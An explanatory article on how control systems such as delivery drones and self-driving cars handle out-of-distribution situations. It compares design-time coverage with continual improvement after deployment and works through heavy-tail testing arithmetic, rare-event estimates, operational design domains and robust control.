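# Out-of-distribution situations in control systems: preparing before release and improving after deployment

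## What an out-of-distribution situation is, and the two ways to prepare for it

A control system repeatedly measures its surroundings or its own state and chooses actions to reach a goal. A thermostat is a simple example; driverless cars, drones and robot arms are more complex ones. The controller is the part that chooses the actions, and its policy is the rule for turning observations into actions. In many recent machines the policy is a neural network trained on examples, and sooner or later such a machine meets a situation that the examples left out. A situation is out-of-distribution (OOD) when it is missing from, or barely represented in, the data and test cases used to design the system.

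In an out-of-distribution situation, a system can perform poorly and still assign high confidence to its wrong outputs. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes speech recognisers trained on clean recordings that make many mistakes on noisy speech, yet assign high confidence to them. An error of this kind in a control system moves a machine instead of just garbling a sentence.

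A running example is the city delivery drone imagined by Stanford roboticists Sinha, Sharma and colleagues in *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* (2022). Its perception system turns sensor readings into an estimate of where the drone is and what surrounds it. A prediction module forecasts how the other objects will move, a planner picks a path, and low-level controllers drive the propellers. The drone moves, the sensors take new readings, and the sequence starts again.

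This is a feedback loop in which each action changes the next observation, so mistakes carry forward and the drone's own behaviour can create unfamiliar data. For example, the engineers might record how other aircraft react to slow, cautious test flights and train the prediction module on those recordings. If the drone then relies on these predictions to fly aggressively, the other aircraft may react in ways that are not in the recordings, even though the city has not changed.

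### Shifted data and rare data

Sinha and colleagues point out that roboticists have no agreed definition of OOD data and that the label covers two different ideas. One is distribution shift, a difference in statistics between the training data and the inputs met in use. If x is an input, such as a camera image, and y is the correct answer, such as the positions of the obstacles in it, then distribution shift means that the joint probability distribution of the training examples, p_train(x, y), differs from that of the examples met in use, p_test(x, y).

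They can differ in several ways:

- In covariate shift, p(x) changes while p(y | x) stays the same. The engineers train the drone's vision on daytime images and the drone flies at night. A tree is still a tree, but it looks different.
- In label shift, p(y) changes while p(x | y) stays the same. A pedestrian detector moves to a country where there are more pedestrians.
- In concept shift, the process linking x and y itself changes. The drone's motors wear out, so the same command in the same conditions now produces a different motion, and a learned model of the drone's dynamics becomes wrong.

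The remedy depends on the kind of shift. Under covariate shift, the correct output for each input stays the same, so engineers can weight each training example by p_test(x)/p_train(x) and retrain. Amodei and colleagues argue that these weights vary greatly unless the two distributions are close, and that nobody can test the assumption that p(y | x) has not changed, so the correction may fail silently. In robotics, more things can shift. *Toward Unified Robot Learning*, a 2026 survey, lists changes in observations, histories, task contexts, dynamics and rewards.

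The other idea is what Sinha and colleagues call functional uncertainty, which is doubt about the individual predictions of a particular trained model f. Unlike shift, which describes populations of inputs, functional uncertainty concerns the region in which f's predictions are good enough to rely on. It can be high even when p_test and p_train are identical.

A little arithmetic shows how. Let the training set hold 100,000 images, drawn fairly from the very city the drone will serve. Let one image in 100,000 show a crane draped in netting. The chance that the training set contains no such crane is (1 − 1/100,000)^100,000, or about 37%. Nothing has shifted, and yet the first draped crane over the route may defeat the detector. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019), a theoretical paper, gives the general version: a sample of n examples from a long-tailed mixture will contain some subpopulations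 once and others not at all. Those with frequencies near 1/n can together weigh enough to hurt accuracy substantially. (The same heavy tail limits any list of situations that designers draw up in advance.)

Training tends to make this worse. Learning algorithms usually minimise the average error, often by giving up accuracy on rare cases to gain accuracy on common ones. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report by a US advisory body, adds that error rates then rise if the rare cases become common. It gives the example of a medical imaging system that moves from a university hospital to one with a very different mix of patients.

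A model can fail on in-distribution data and succeed on out-of-distribution data. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) gradually brightened the test images for a ten-class image classifier. Accuracy was 93.7% on the originals and still 80.4% at a brightness factor of two, then fell to 55.2% at three and 37.9% at four. It is unclear where in that series the images become out-of-distribution. The researchers conclude that, strictly, only the training data are indisputably in-distribution.

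They would rather ask whether an input is within the model's scope, D_f = {x : f(x) = Ω(x)}, where Ω(x) is the true answer. An input is "out of model scope" if the model gets it wrong, even if the input is familiar. Engineers can apply this definition to a labelled test set by comparing f(x) with Ω(x). In flight the true answer is unknown, so any detector aboard the drone has to rely on indirect signs, such as unfamiliarity.

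*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) keeps all of these notions and adds the operational design domain (ODD), meaning the stated conditions, such as roads, weather and speeds, for which engineers design a system. The paper's example is a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft, but the same distinctions apply to the drone. If the drone's ODD is daylight, a night flight violates the ODD. A new kind of kite at noon is inside the ODD but outside the training distribution. A plain grey wall that the detector misreads, despite thousands of grey walls in the training set, is only out of model scope. A check on the clock would catch only the night flight.

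### Competence of the whole system

The drone is likely to crash if its detector misses a nearby tree, but most likely nothing happens if it misses a distant bird of an unfamiliar breed. An accuracy score counts each as one missed object.

That contrast is central to Sinha and colleagues' argument for a system-level view. They focus on competence, which is how well the whole system, and not one model inside it, performs in a given situation. A second sensor may pick up the tree, or the planner may already have the drone flying slowly enough for the next image to correct the mistake. They note that learned components can err often while failures of the whole system stay extremely rare. A detector's error count may therefore be a poor measure of the danger. The whole system can also perform worse than its parts. Landing can be a sensible response to an unreliable detector, but it is dangerous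 if the drone lands on a busy road.

*EqC* (2026), a paper on robots that keep learning, makes the same distinction between unfamiliar situations and failures for robot arms. It labels each run only by its outcome, because a robot may handle an unfamiliar scene perfectly well and often fails in a familiar one when a contact slips, something blocks the camera's view or small control errors add up. A system that called a human to every unfamiliar scene would interrupt successful runs and still miss many failures.

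Sinha and colleagues then divide the problem by timescale.

The shortest timescale is a single decision. At high speed, one missed detection in one image can make a collision unavoidable, so the drone needs a way to recognize within the control loop that its detector has become unreliable, and a safe action to take when that happens. It can't simply decline to act, because hovering or falling also has consequences.

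Over a whole task, such as one delivery, a drone's inputs arrive in correlated runs. Engineers train its vision model on shuffled images from many trips and kinds of weather, but a single flight usually has one kind of weather. If the detector is poor in fog, it will make errors one after another throughout a foggy flight, and a drone that can tolerate one missed detection may not tolerate twenty in a row. The drone can reduce this risk itself, for instance by avoiding sharp manoeuvres in conditions where its model of its own dynamics is based on little data.

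The longest timescale is the data lifecycle, in which engineers deploy the drones, evaluate them, retrain the models and deploy again. Sinha and colleagues describe development at this timescale as a feedback loop. A small drone cannot store all the data it records, but saving data only after a crash would give engineers too little to learn from, because crashes are rare in a reliable system.

### Covering situations in advance, or learning from them afterwards

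Design-time coverage is the older of the two strategies. Engineers state the ODD, split it into scenarios, work out what could go wrong in each, collect training data for all of them, and test the system scenario by scenario before release. Mistakes found in simulation hurt nobody, and a regulator can examine the evidence before the public bears any risk. The strategy works well when few things can go wrong and the designers know them all. Amodei and colleagues give the example of a robot helicopter with a hard-coded climb that overrides the learned policy near the ground. Coverage also helps in situations the designers did not list. Sinha and colleagues review machine-learning results in which training larger models on larger and more diverse datasets is among the measures that most improve performance under distribution shift.

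The objection is that the list cannot cover every situation a system might face. Agia (2026) argues in a Stanford dissertation, *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, that everyday environments are so varied and changeable that deployed robots will eventually meet situations they get wrong, however large or diverse their training data is. The National Academies report adds that engineers can test a novelty detector only on novel situations they already have examples of, and that nobody can check before release whether these resemble the ones to come.

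In the other strategy, continual improvement, release is one step in a design cycle. Engineers repeatedly change the deployed system based on situations it has met, so that it can handle more of them. The idea developed gradually. In 2016 Amodei and colleagues asked what a system should do once it has detected that it is out of distribution. They suggested that it could ask a human, switch to a conservative policy, or gather more information, for example by moving closer to the source of an unclear sound. They noted that in a time-critical situation there may be no time to ask a human. They also doubted that designers could hard-code protections against every possible failure of, say, an agent running a power grid.

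Langley (2019), in *Open-World Learning for Radically Autonomous Agents*, went further and called for systems that repair themselves. The example is an underwater vehicle built for shallow coastal water that strays into a region of strong currents, propeller-fouling kelp and volcanic vents whose chemistry degrades its batteries. An agent that performs acceptably in some range of environments, and has limited experience of a sudden, unannounced change, must work out when the change happened and what revised expertise would restore acceptable performance. To do this, it needs four elements, which perform the task, compare observations with expectations, diagnose which piece of expertise is at fault, and repair that piece, because relearning everything would be too slow.

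Weyns and Andersson (2023), in *From Self-Adaptation to Self-Evolution Leveraging the Operational Design Domain*, put the same ambition in terms of the ODD, which they define broadly enough to include the system's requirements. A self-adaptive system switches between configurations inside its ODD. A self-evolving one enlarges it:

ODD_after = ODD_initial ∪ ODD_extension

When the system meets something its designers did not anticipate, it would go to a safe state, look for a software component that covers the extension, try the new design in a sandbox and then install it. Weyns and Andersson illustrate this with a network of battery-powered sensors. The network can adapt to varying interference by changing its radio power, but raising its maximum throughput from 30 to 40 packets per second needs a capability that the first design lacked. They call the architecture exploratory and in parts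 speculative, which is fair because people request the extra throughput in the example, so the system does not have to detect by itself that anything is new.

By 2025 a less autonomous version had reached official advice. The National Academies report finds that systems in open worlds, where new kinds of object keep turning up, need an "outer loop" of detection, data collection and retraining. Frueh (2025), in *Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings*, quotes Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist on the report's committee, who wants human organisations as well as software to carry out that loop. For the delivery drone, in a city that has just hung festival banners across its streets, the cycle would run as follows:

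1. Detect. A runtime monitor, a component that judges during operation whether the system is trustworthy in the present situation, flags the first banner.
2. Stay safe. The drone switches to a fallback, a simpler behaviour such as stopping or landing.
3. Record. It stores the images and its own actions from the moments around the alarm.
4. Learn. Engineers work out what was new, label the images, add similar ones and retrain the detector. In some designs the controller updates itself.
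5. Check. They test the new version on banners, and on everything the old version could already do.
6. Release again. The new version goes to the whole fleet, and the cycle starts over.

*Physical AI* (2026), a review of learning in embodied systems, treats the diagnosis implicit in step four as a separate function, because a system that can identify which factor changed can limit its learning to the affected parts.

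The obvious drawback of the cycle is that some drone has to encounter the first banner. If the monitor misses it, the drone may neither stop safely nor record the encounter, which would leave the later steps without data. Not every machine needs the cycle. A warehouse robot in a predictable building, for example, may gain little from it. *Position* (2026) argues that deployed systems trained by trial and error should keep learning, but it exempts some of them.

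Few of these researchers would choose one strategy alone. They disagree about where further engineering effort does more good, which depends on how much of the remaining risk lies in situations nobody would have listed and on whether the system can survive its first encounter with one. Dietterich (2025), in *Integrating machine learning into safety-critical systems*, asks for both kinds of work. The slides begin with deliberate data collection for every scenario in the ODD. They end by treating the finished design as one path through a space of possible designs, with the design process "kept on standby" so that engineers can resume it when something new appears.

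## Why no list of situations made in advance is complete

The risk from situations nobody would have listed depends on why lists are incomplete. Engineers give several reasons. Ordinary things combine in too many ways to list. Many dangerous events are too rare to appear in any affordable amount of data. The world changes after the designers finish the list, and it may be too large for any model to represent fully. These problems are easy to confuse, but a remedy for one may not help with another.

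### Combinations, rare events and change

The number of situations grows by multiplication. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, describe the set of operating states Ω as a product of d condition factors, so its size is

|Ω| = |Ω₁| × |Ω₂| × … × |Ω_d|

Ten factors, such as weather, light and road surface, with ten values each give ten billion states. Most are probably unremarkable, but some are not, and it is hard to tell which from the individual factors alone. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Philip Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving car safety for about thirty years, gives the example of a pedestrian, a pole and a stop sign. If the pole is fixed in the ground and the pedestrian is resting a hand on it, the car should stop, let the person cross and drive on. If the person is holding a loose pole, this is a construction worker, and the car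 must stay where it is until the worker turns the sign to "slow". Any good training set contains pedestrians, poles and stop signs, but it may not contain both of these arrangements.

Designers could write a more detailed list, but they would have to stop somewhere. Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception*, note that a description of an intersection for a camera system would need lighting, weather, colours and textures as well as lanes and traffic lights, and that the combinations are practically infinite at the level of pixels. A test suite has the same limit. Koopman, Kane and Black (2019), in *Credible Autonomy Safety Argumentation*, borrow the term "pesticide paradox" from software testing: a system that engineers have debugged until it passes a set of tests is free only of the bugs those tests can find, and it may still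 fail in a slightly different situation.

A list can also miss situations because they are rare, as with the draped crane that was missing from the drone's training images. Koopman compares this problem to studying a lottery by looking at a million Powerball tickets. The odds of the grand prize are about 1 in 292 million, so the sample almost certainly contains no winner, even though the grand prize is why people buy tickets. Severe crashes are also rare and consequential, so a large sample of driving can miss them too.

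Simulation does not automatically supply the situations missing from a developer's data. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (Koopman and Wagner, 2020) describes a hypothetical developer who collects 100 million miles of road data, uses them as the basis for 10 billion miles of simulation, and checks the simulator against 10 million miles of road tests. An event that happens once per 100 million miles has a 37% chance of being absent from the road data and a 90% chance of being absent from the road tests. The simulator can replay the collected events any number of times, but someone has to think of a missing event before it can appear in simulation.

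Even a complete list would go out of date as conditions change. Abrecht and colleagues mention electric scooters, which are missing from many detection datasets. A detector trained on those datasets would generally label the rider a pedestrian, although the rider moves much faster than one. A list made before anyone rode scooters would not have included them, however much work went into it. Seasons, fashions and ageing sensors also shift the inputs. How much this matters depends on the pace of change, and a yearly update might be enough where the environment changes slowly.

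### A world larger than the model

The big world hypothesis of the reinforcement-learning researchers Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton implies that more data will not always overcome the problems of rarity and combinations. According to the summary of a talk by Javed in Amii's *AI Seminar Series 2023 Khurram Javed* (2023), in many problems the world is several orders of magnitude larger than the agent, and the agent cannot represent the best policy even with infinite data. Such an agent has to choose what to keep. For example, a delivery drone may have room for a good model of this month's streets, but not of the whole city in every season. It may do better to keep relearning than to rely on a less accurate model averaged over all those conditions.

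*Embedded World-Models* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2018), an earlier paper on a related idea, points out that an agent is part of the world it models. A fully detailed model of that world would have to include the agent itself, and that part alone would be as big as the whole agent.

Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) express this idea mathematically in *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*. They represent the agent as a program running inside a larger computation, as a pattern of cells can run inside Conway's Game of Life, a grid whose simple rules can simulate any computer. The surrounding computation has more capacity than the agent, however large the agent is, and in their setting any agent that stops learning is suboptimal.

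That last result depends heavily on the choice of goal. The experiments score agents on "interactivity", measured as the amount by which continued learning reduces an agent's prediction error, compared with a baseline agent that has stopped learning. An agent that stops learning can hardly do well on this score. A delivery drone has a different goal, and a drone with a frozen policy that is far from optimal may still deliver parcels for years without hitting anyone. The big world hypothesis is a good reason to doubt that any fixed policy is the best one, but a weaker reason to doubt that a fixed policy can be safe.

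*On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a thesis, reports Javed and Sutton's argument that faster computers do not solve the problem, because more computing power also lets agents sense the world at higher fidelity, which gives them more to model. The thesis also describes a rival view, the platonic representation hypothesis of Huh and colleagues, which holds that large models are converging on a shared picture of reality. If that is right, an agent trained in a good enough learned simulator should work in the real world without further training. The thesis develops methods for both possibilities.

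A model can also leave out a hazard in the scene it is currently handling. In *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) consider a car turning left across traffic while an obstacle hides a pedestrian. If the car's model has already dropped the hidden area, later risk calculations can't reliably restore it. Better calibration, which means adjusting a model's stated probabilities to match how often things happen, doesn't help either, because the hazard isn't among the possibilities the model considers.

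### Koopman's billion test miles

None of this says how much the missing situations matter. A list could omit a million situations that together cause one crash a century. Koopman (2018), in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, a set of slides for a NASA workshop, made the question concrete by asking where a developer would be after a billion miles of validation testing. (By the same slides' reckoning, that is about 25 round trips on every road in the world.)

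Koopman assumes that the car meets an unsafe surprise once per million miles, so the billion-mile test turns up about 1,000 of them. He then compares two worlds with this same overall rate. One has 100 kinds of surprise, each met once per 100 million miles, and the other has 100,000 kinds, each met once per 100 billion miles.

If surprises of each kind arrive independently and at a steady rate, the expected share of kinds that the test finds is

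share seen = 1 − exp(−miles driven / miles per occurrence)

With 100 kinds, the fraction inside the brackets is 1 billion / 100 million = 10, and the share seen is 99.995%. Each kind has come up about ten times, and the engineers may have fixed them all.

If there are 100,000 kinds of surprise and each occurs on average once per 100 billion miles, a billion miles of testing will reveal just under 1% of them, or about 995. Even if the engineers repair all of these perfectly, the remaining 99,005 kinds will still produce a surprise once per 1.01 million miles on average, which is only about 1% less frequent than before.

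In Koopman's example, all kinds of surprise are equally common, which would not be true of real surprises. A mixture of common and rare kinds is more realistic, and it can make early progress misleading. Suppose half of the surprises come from 50 kinds that each occur once per 100 million miles, and the other half from 50,000 kinds that each occur once per 100 billion miles. After a billion miles, with every kind seen so far fixed, surprises occur once per 2.02 million miles instead of once per million. A second billion miles would reduce the rate by only about 1%, although the developer might expect it to halve again.

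### Estimating the unseen from a log

A developer at the end of such a test does not know how many kinds of surprise exist. The log of surprises can still help, through an estimate that I. J. Good published in 1953 and developed with Alan Turing. Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar (2026), in *Rarity of Singletons Matters*, give it as

chance that the next surprise is of a new kind ≈ Φ₁ / n

where n is the number of surprises in the log and Φ₁ is the number of kinds that appear in it exactly once. In Koopman's world of 100,000 kinds, about 990 of the 1,000 surprises are the only one of their kind, so the estimate is 99%. In the world of 100 kinds, almost every kind has repeated and the estimate is close to zero.

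The formula follows from a short calculation. If a kind of surprise comes up m times on average in a test of this length, it fails to appear with probability e^(−m) and appears exactly once with probability m·e^(−m). The chance that the next surprise is of this kind, and that the kind is new, is its share of all surprises multiplied by the chance that the test missed it, or (m/n)·e^(−m). This equals the probability that the kind appears exactly once, divided by n. Adding up over all kinds gives the formula, which can be used without knowing how many kinds there are or how common each one is.

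Developers can also use the estimate to predict, before making any repairs, how often surprises will occur afterward. If engineers fix every kind in the log, the remaining surprises will occur at a rate of about Φ₁ divided by the distance driven in the test. For the heavy-tailed world, this is 990 per billion miles, or one per 1.01 million miles, which matches Koopman's answer.

Koopman's blog post *Surprise Metrics (Metrics Episode 12)* (2020) recommends tracking how often surprises occur, and notes that the rate may rise again if the outside world changes. Tracking the rate is sensible, but at the start of testing it is the same in both of his worlds, and only repeated surprises distinguish them.

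*Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) puts the worst-case mean squared error of the estimate at about 0.61/n for a log of n surprises. With 1,000 surprises, the typical error is at most 2.5 percentage points, small enough to distinguish 99% from zero. With 15, it is about 20 points. Vipulanandan and colleagues worry about such small logs, where one or two events more or less can change the estimate a great deal. Their correction pulls the estimate towards 50% when most of the logged events occurred only once.

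A related formula, the Good–Toulmin estimator, predicts how many new kinds of surprise will appear if testing continues, but Vipulanandan and colleagues note that it can become unstable once the extra testing exceeds the original amount. Surprises recorded over a billion miles can therefore support a forecast for the next billion miles, but not for the next hundred billion. Both formulas also assume that the world stays the same and, importantly, that someone can tell whether two surprises are of the same kind.

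### The curse of rarity

A learning system may be unable to learn from a rare event even when the event is in its data. *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* (Liu and Feng, 2024) calls this the curse of rarity. Safety-critical events are so rare, and driving involves so many variables, that most of the available data contain very little information about those events.

Their argument concerns how a neural network learns. At each training step, the algorithm estimates a gradient, the direction in which to adjust the network's parameters, by averaging over a batch of examples. Suppose that only the safety-critical examples carry useful information. The ordinary examples pull the parameters in directions that cancel out on average, but within any one batch they don't quite cancel, and the remainder is noise. Liu and Feng compare this estimate with another that sets the contribution of every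 ordinary example to zero. Both are correct on average. If P(B) is the probability of a critical event, and r = −log₁₀ P(B) is its rarity, then

variance using all examples ≥ 10^r × variance using critical examples only

For events that make up a millionth of the data, r is 6, and the ordinary estimate has at least a million times the variance.

Liu and Feng describe this as exponential growth with rarity because they define rarity, r, as a logarithm. Since 10^r equals 1/P(B), an event half as common only doubles the variance. The theorem also relies on the simplifying assumptions that ordinary examples contribute nothing on average and that the size of an example's gradient does not depend on whether the example is critical. Liu and Feng expect the second assumption to hold best early in training, when the parameters are still nearly random.

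In safety-critical perception, common cases often outnumber rare ones by more than a million to one, but Liu and Feng find that existing methods for unbalanced data usually handle imbalances of less than a thousand to one. Dangerous runs of misread frames are even rarer than single errors, and they become rarer as the car gets safer.

Rarity also makes testing difficult. Liu and Feng's *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (2022), an earlier version of the argument, estimates that human drivers have about one fatal crash per 100 million miles, so validating a car against that level takes hundreds of millions of miles and sometimes hundreds of billions. Importance sampling, a standard statistical technique for rare events, draws the rare cases more often than they occur and corrects for this afterwards. Its variance can grow exponentially with the number of variables, so it works for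 short driving scenes with few road users. Deep learning handles many variables much better, but rarity hampers it. *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* (2025) likewise treats high dimensionality and rarity as two curses that act together when engineers evaluate the safety of robots and vehicles.

Training on the rare events alone requires someone to identify them first. The 2022 version argues that a learner needs near misses as well as crashes, because it has to compare what went wrong with what went right. *Accurately Predicting Probabilities of Safety-Critical Rare Events for Intelligent Systems* (Bai, Yang and colleagues, 2024) trains a predictor of danger in several stages, increasing the share of rare events in the dataset at each stage.

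Liu and Feng maintain that the shape of the tail "is not essential" to the problem, whereas Koopman describes two worlds with the same total rate of surprises and opposite outcomes. These positions conflict less than they seem to, because rarity and the number of kinds of surprise cause different difficulties. Rarity alone is enough to hamper a learner. Even in Koopman's world of 100 kinds, a network trained on the raw driving log would find one surprise per million miles and learn little from it. The number of kinds decides whether engineers can succeed by finding and fixing them one by one. With 100 kinds they can, because a billion miles of testing gives them a nearly complete list to work through by hand.

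### The same arithmetic after release

Koopman's calculation also applies after release. A fleet in service drives many more miles than a test programme, but continual improvement would still be slow to remove the tail of rare surprises that no affordable test reaches. If engineers repair one kind of surprise at a time, half of the 100,000 kinds will have appeared only after 100 billion × ln 2, or about 69 billion miles. A fleet of 100,000 cars, each driving 50,000 miles a year, would need almost fourteen years to drive that far. Even if every repair worked immediately and reached every car at once, the fleet would have met 50,000 unsafe surprises by then, and it would still meet another every two million miles.

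In *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), Koopman warns that a heavy tail could defeat a simple "drive/fail/fix" process. He concludes that vehicles must handle novelty robustly and detect when they encounter a surprise.

Improvement therefore has to reach beyond the case that prompted it. A small extension of Koopman's sum gives a sense of how far. Suppose that the 100,000 kinds fall into equal groups, and that repairing any one member of a group fixes the whole group. After a billion miles:

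| Kinds fixed by one repair | Separate groups | Share of groups met | Surprises after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 1% | one per 1.01 million miles |
| 10 | 10,000 | 9.5% | one per 1.11 million miles |
| 100 | 1,000 | 63% | one per 2.7 million miles |
| 1,000 | 100 | 99.995% | one per 22 billion miles |

A repair that covers ten kinds of situation hardly helps, but one that covers a thousand turns Koopman's hopeless world into his easy one. The table applies equally to repairs made during testing, so it doesn't support releasing a system early. Release does add many more miles and situations that did not exist during testing, such as the electric scooter.

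People seem to generalise broadly. Liu and Feng note that humans typically learn to drive in under a hundred hours, far too little time to meet most dangers even once. Koopman recalls seeing a person at the roadside and a dog in the middle of the road. He slowed down because something felt odd, and he needed no earlier example of the situation to do so. The dog was standing on its hind legs, straining against a cable leash that he could not see, and driving between the two would have snagged the leash.

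Researchers disagree about whether machines can do the same. Liu and Feng list better generalisation and reasoning as one of three ways out of the curse, alongside training on more rare-event data and making dangerous events less frequent, and they see promise in large language and vision-language models. Koopman is more sceptical. He points out that retraining may fail even on the case it targets, citing a school district's unsuccessful attempt to help Waymo's cars learn to stop for school buses. He suspects that systems that learn the whole task, from sensor to steering, are harder to correct this way.

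### How heavy real tails are

Koopman's 100,000 kinds are an illustration, not a measurement, and he is fairly careful in his claims about the heavy tail. The 2018 slide that introduces it has a question mark in its title. Koopman and Wagner write only that if triggering events have a heavy tail, finding enough of them before release may be uneconomic. In the recent essay, Koopman expects open-world driving to have such a tail and says it "might" be too heavy for full autonomy to be practical. Crash and disengagement rates can't be used to tell whether the tail is heavy, because both worlds in his illustration have the same rate.

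Pal and colleagues offer a newer estimate, using data from wearable motion sensors and hospitals instead of roads. They define blind-spot mass as the total probability of all states that appear fewer than τ times in the data. With τ = 1, this is the chance of meeting a new state, which the Good–Turing formula estimates. With τ = 5, they put blind-spot mass at about 95% in both the sensor data and the records of 275 hospital admissions.

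Those figures depend on how finely the states are divided. One of the wearable datasets has 1,533 five-second windows and 14 activities, such as walking. Adding sensor tilt raises the number of observed states to 44, and adding movement intensity raises it to 78. The 95% figure comes from a still finer division, which the researchers chose to imitate field conditions. In the hospital data, they grouped patients by the first four digits of the main diagnosis code. With only 275 admissions, many codes would have a few patients at most, so the result reflects a small sample as well as a heavy tail.

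A rarely seen state, like an unfamiliar image, also need not be one in which the system fails. Pal and colleagues split a model's accuracy into two parts, where B is the blind-spot mass:

accuracy = (1 − B) × accuracy on well-covered states + B × accuracy on the rest

If B is 0.95 and a model is right 90% of the time overall, it must be right at least 89% of the time on the thinly covered states. Such a model is evidently generalising, so its long list of rare states would be a poor guide to how dangerous it is.

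Any count of the kinds of surprise on the road depends on how the surprises are grouped. A pedestrian in a yellow raincoat and a construction worker in a yellow vest are two kinds for a detector that needs separate training on each, but one kind for a detector that learns from either to recognise people in yellow. It is useful to define a kind as the set of situations that one repair fixes, so the weight of the tail of rare kinds depends on the learner as well as the road. To measure that weight, a developer could replay the whole log of past surprises after each repair and count how many others the new version now handles.

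## How far preparation before release can go

Preparation can be good enough even when designers have not listed every situation a machine might meet. They can keep the machine out of most unlisted situations, prove that it withstands many others, search a simulator for the worst of the rest, and train the machine to cope with conditions nobody simulated. Each method depends on different assumptions, so one can often handle a situation that another misses.

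### Restricting the operational design domain

The simplest way to handle a situation is to keep the system out of it. A delivery drone that flies only by day, in light wind and along fixed routes never has to recognise a tree at night, but it is less useful. For this to work, designers must be able to state which conditions matter, and the drone must be able to tell when it is about to leave the permitted ones.

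It is hard to specify a system's operational design domain (ODD), the conditions it is designed to operate in. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the parameters of an ODD, such as an aircraft's altitude, from the relations between them. For example, a safe landing speed depends on weather and visibility. Experts can often give a range for each parameter, but a list of ranges permits every combination of values within those ranges, and many of the relations are almost impossible to define beforehand.

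Christensen and colleagues therefore derive the ODD from recorded data. They describe each recorded moment by a list of numbers, x_i, and give any new condition x a score for its closeness to that moment:

α_i(x) = exp(−½ (x − x_i)ᵀ Σ_i⁻¹ (x − x_i))

The matrix Σ_i sets how quickly the score falls with distance. The scores for all N recorded moments combine into one:

α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) × (1 − α₂(x)) × … × (1 − α_N(x))

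A condition belongs to the ODD if α(x) reaches a threshold ζ. With a single parameter, a condition one length scale from its only recorded neighbour scores 0.61, and a second neighbour at the same distance raises this to 0.85. A condition three length scales from its only neighbour scores 0.01. Engineers set ζ using recordings they held back and a stated limit on how often good conditions may be excluded. If they also have examples of conditions outside the ODD, the algorithm narrows the nearby kernels until every example scores well below ζ.

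The resulting region can follow a curved boundary, whereas a simple convex shape around the same data may include conditions that don't belong. But the region is limited by what was recorded. It may exclude a safe condition in which nobody flew, and a hazard that is not among the parameters, such as a new kind of kite, doesn't affect the score.

A boundary also doesn't show how common each condition inside it is, which matters when engineers turn test results into a failure rate. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) illustrates this with a classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. Its measured accuracy is 94% on a test set of 900 cats and 100 dogs, but 86% on a set of 100 cats and 900 dogs. With cats and dogs in the proportions found in Germany, its accuracy is 90.7%.

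Wiesbrock attaches probabilities to a structured description of the operational design domain and demonstrates the method for automatic trains. Modellers enter how often each condition occurs and how some conditions depend on others, and an algorithm computes a full probability distribution. Engineers can then draw representative test cases or reweight old test results. The modellers still need to know the frequencies, which are hardest to estimate for rare conditions.

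### Guarantees against every disturbance in a set

Robust control, a branch of control engineering, can cover infinitely many situations with one proof. Trodden, Maestre and Ishii (2025), in *On the Limits of Robust Control Under Adversarial Disturbances*, use the standard model

x_{k+1} = A x_k + B u_k + w_k

Here x_k is the machine's state at step k, such as its position and velocity, and u_k is the controller's action, which has limited strength. The disturbance w_k, such as a gust of wind, can be anything in a stated set W. A controller is robust on a safe region Y if

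x_k ∈ Y for every start x₀ ∈ Y, every step k ≥ 0 and every disturbance w_k ∈ W

Nobody needs to have recorded or imagined the particular sequence of gusts.

Suppose the drone starts at the centre of its flight corridor and has to stay within 2 metres of the centre. At each step it can correct its position by up to 0.5 metres, and the wind can push it by up to 0.4 metres. If it always aims for the centre, it is never more than 0.4 metres off. If the wind instead pushes it by 0.6 metres in the same direction at every step, the drone drifts downwind by at least 0.1 metres per step whatever the controller does, and it leaves the corridor within 21 steps. Trodden and colleagues derive formulas for disturbance sizes above which no controller can keep the state of a general linear system in the required region.

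The guarantee does not hold outside W, but the drone will not always crash. After a single 0.6-metre gust, it would be back within its usual 0.4 metres in two steps.

Designers can't choose an enormous W, because the machine would need stronger motors or wider margins. *Understanding Robust Control Theory Via Stick Balancing* (2016) describes a subtler limit, the "waterbed effect" in unstable systems such as a stick balanced on a hand, in which a controller that keeps amplification low at some frequencies must have more of it at others.

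W and the safety margins often come from data or simulation. *From Data to Safe Mobile Robot Navigation* (2025) calibrates a "tube", a margin around the planned path that should contain every disturbed path. In simulation, a quadrotor stays inside this tube while avoiding an obstacle. *Aerobatic maneuvers in insect-scale flapping-wing aerial robots* (2025) estimates the tube for a tiny flapping robot by simulating many disturbed flights. If the data or simulations leave out the strongest gusts, the tube will be too narrow.

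The gap is bigger for machines that rely on learned perception, because the model used by Trodden and colleagues assumes that the controller knows the state exactly. If a drone's detector misses a draped crane, the drone can stay inside its tube and still hit the crane, because the tube only accounts for pushes of limited size.

### ISO 21448 and combinatorial testing

ISO 21448, a standard for road vehicles, deals with hazards that arise even though nothing has broken, for instance because a car cannot perceive its surroundings correctly. Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann (2024), in *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic*, summarise how it works. The standard sorts scenarios by whether the developers know about them and whether they lead to hazardous behaviour, which gives four areas:

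| | Hazardous | Not hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Evaluate the risk and modify the system until it is acceptable | No modification needed |
| Unknown | Use statistical testing to show that the remaining risk is low enough | No modification needed, but developers cannot yet tell these from the hazardous ones |

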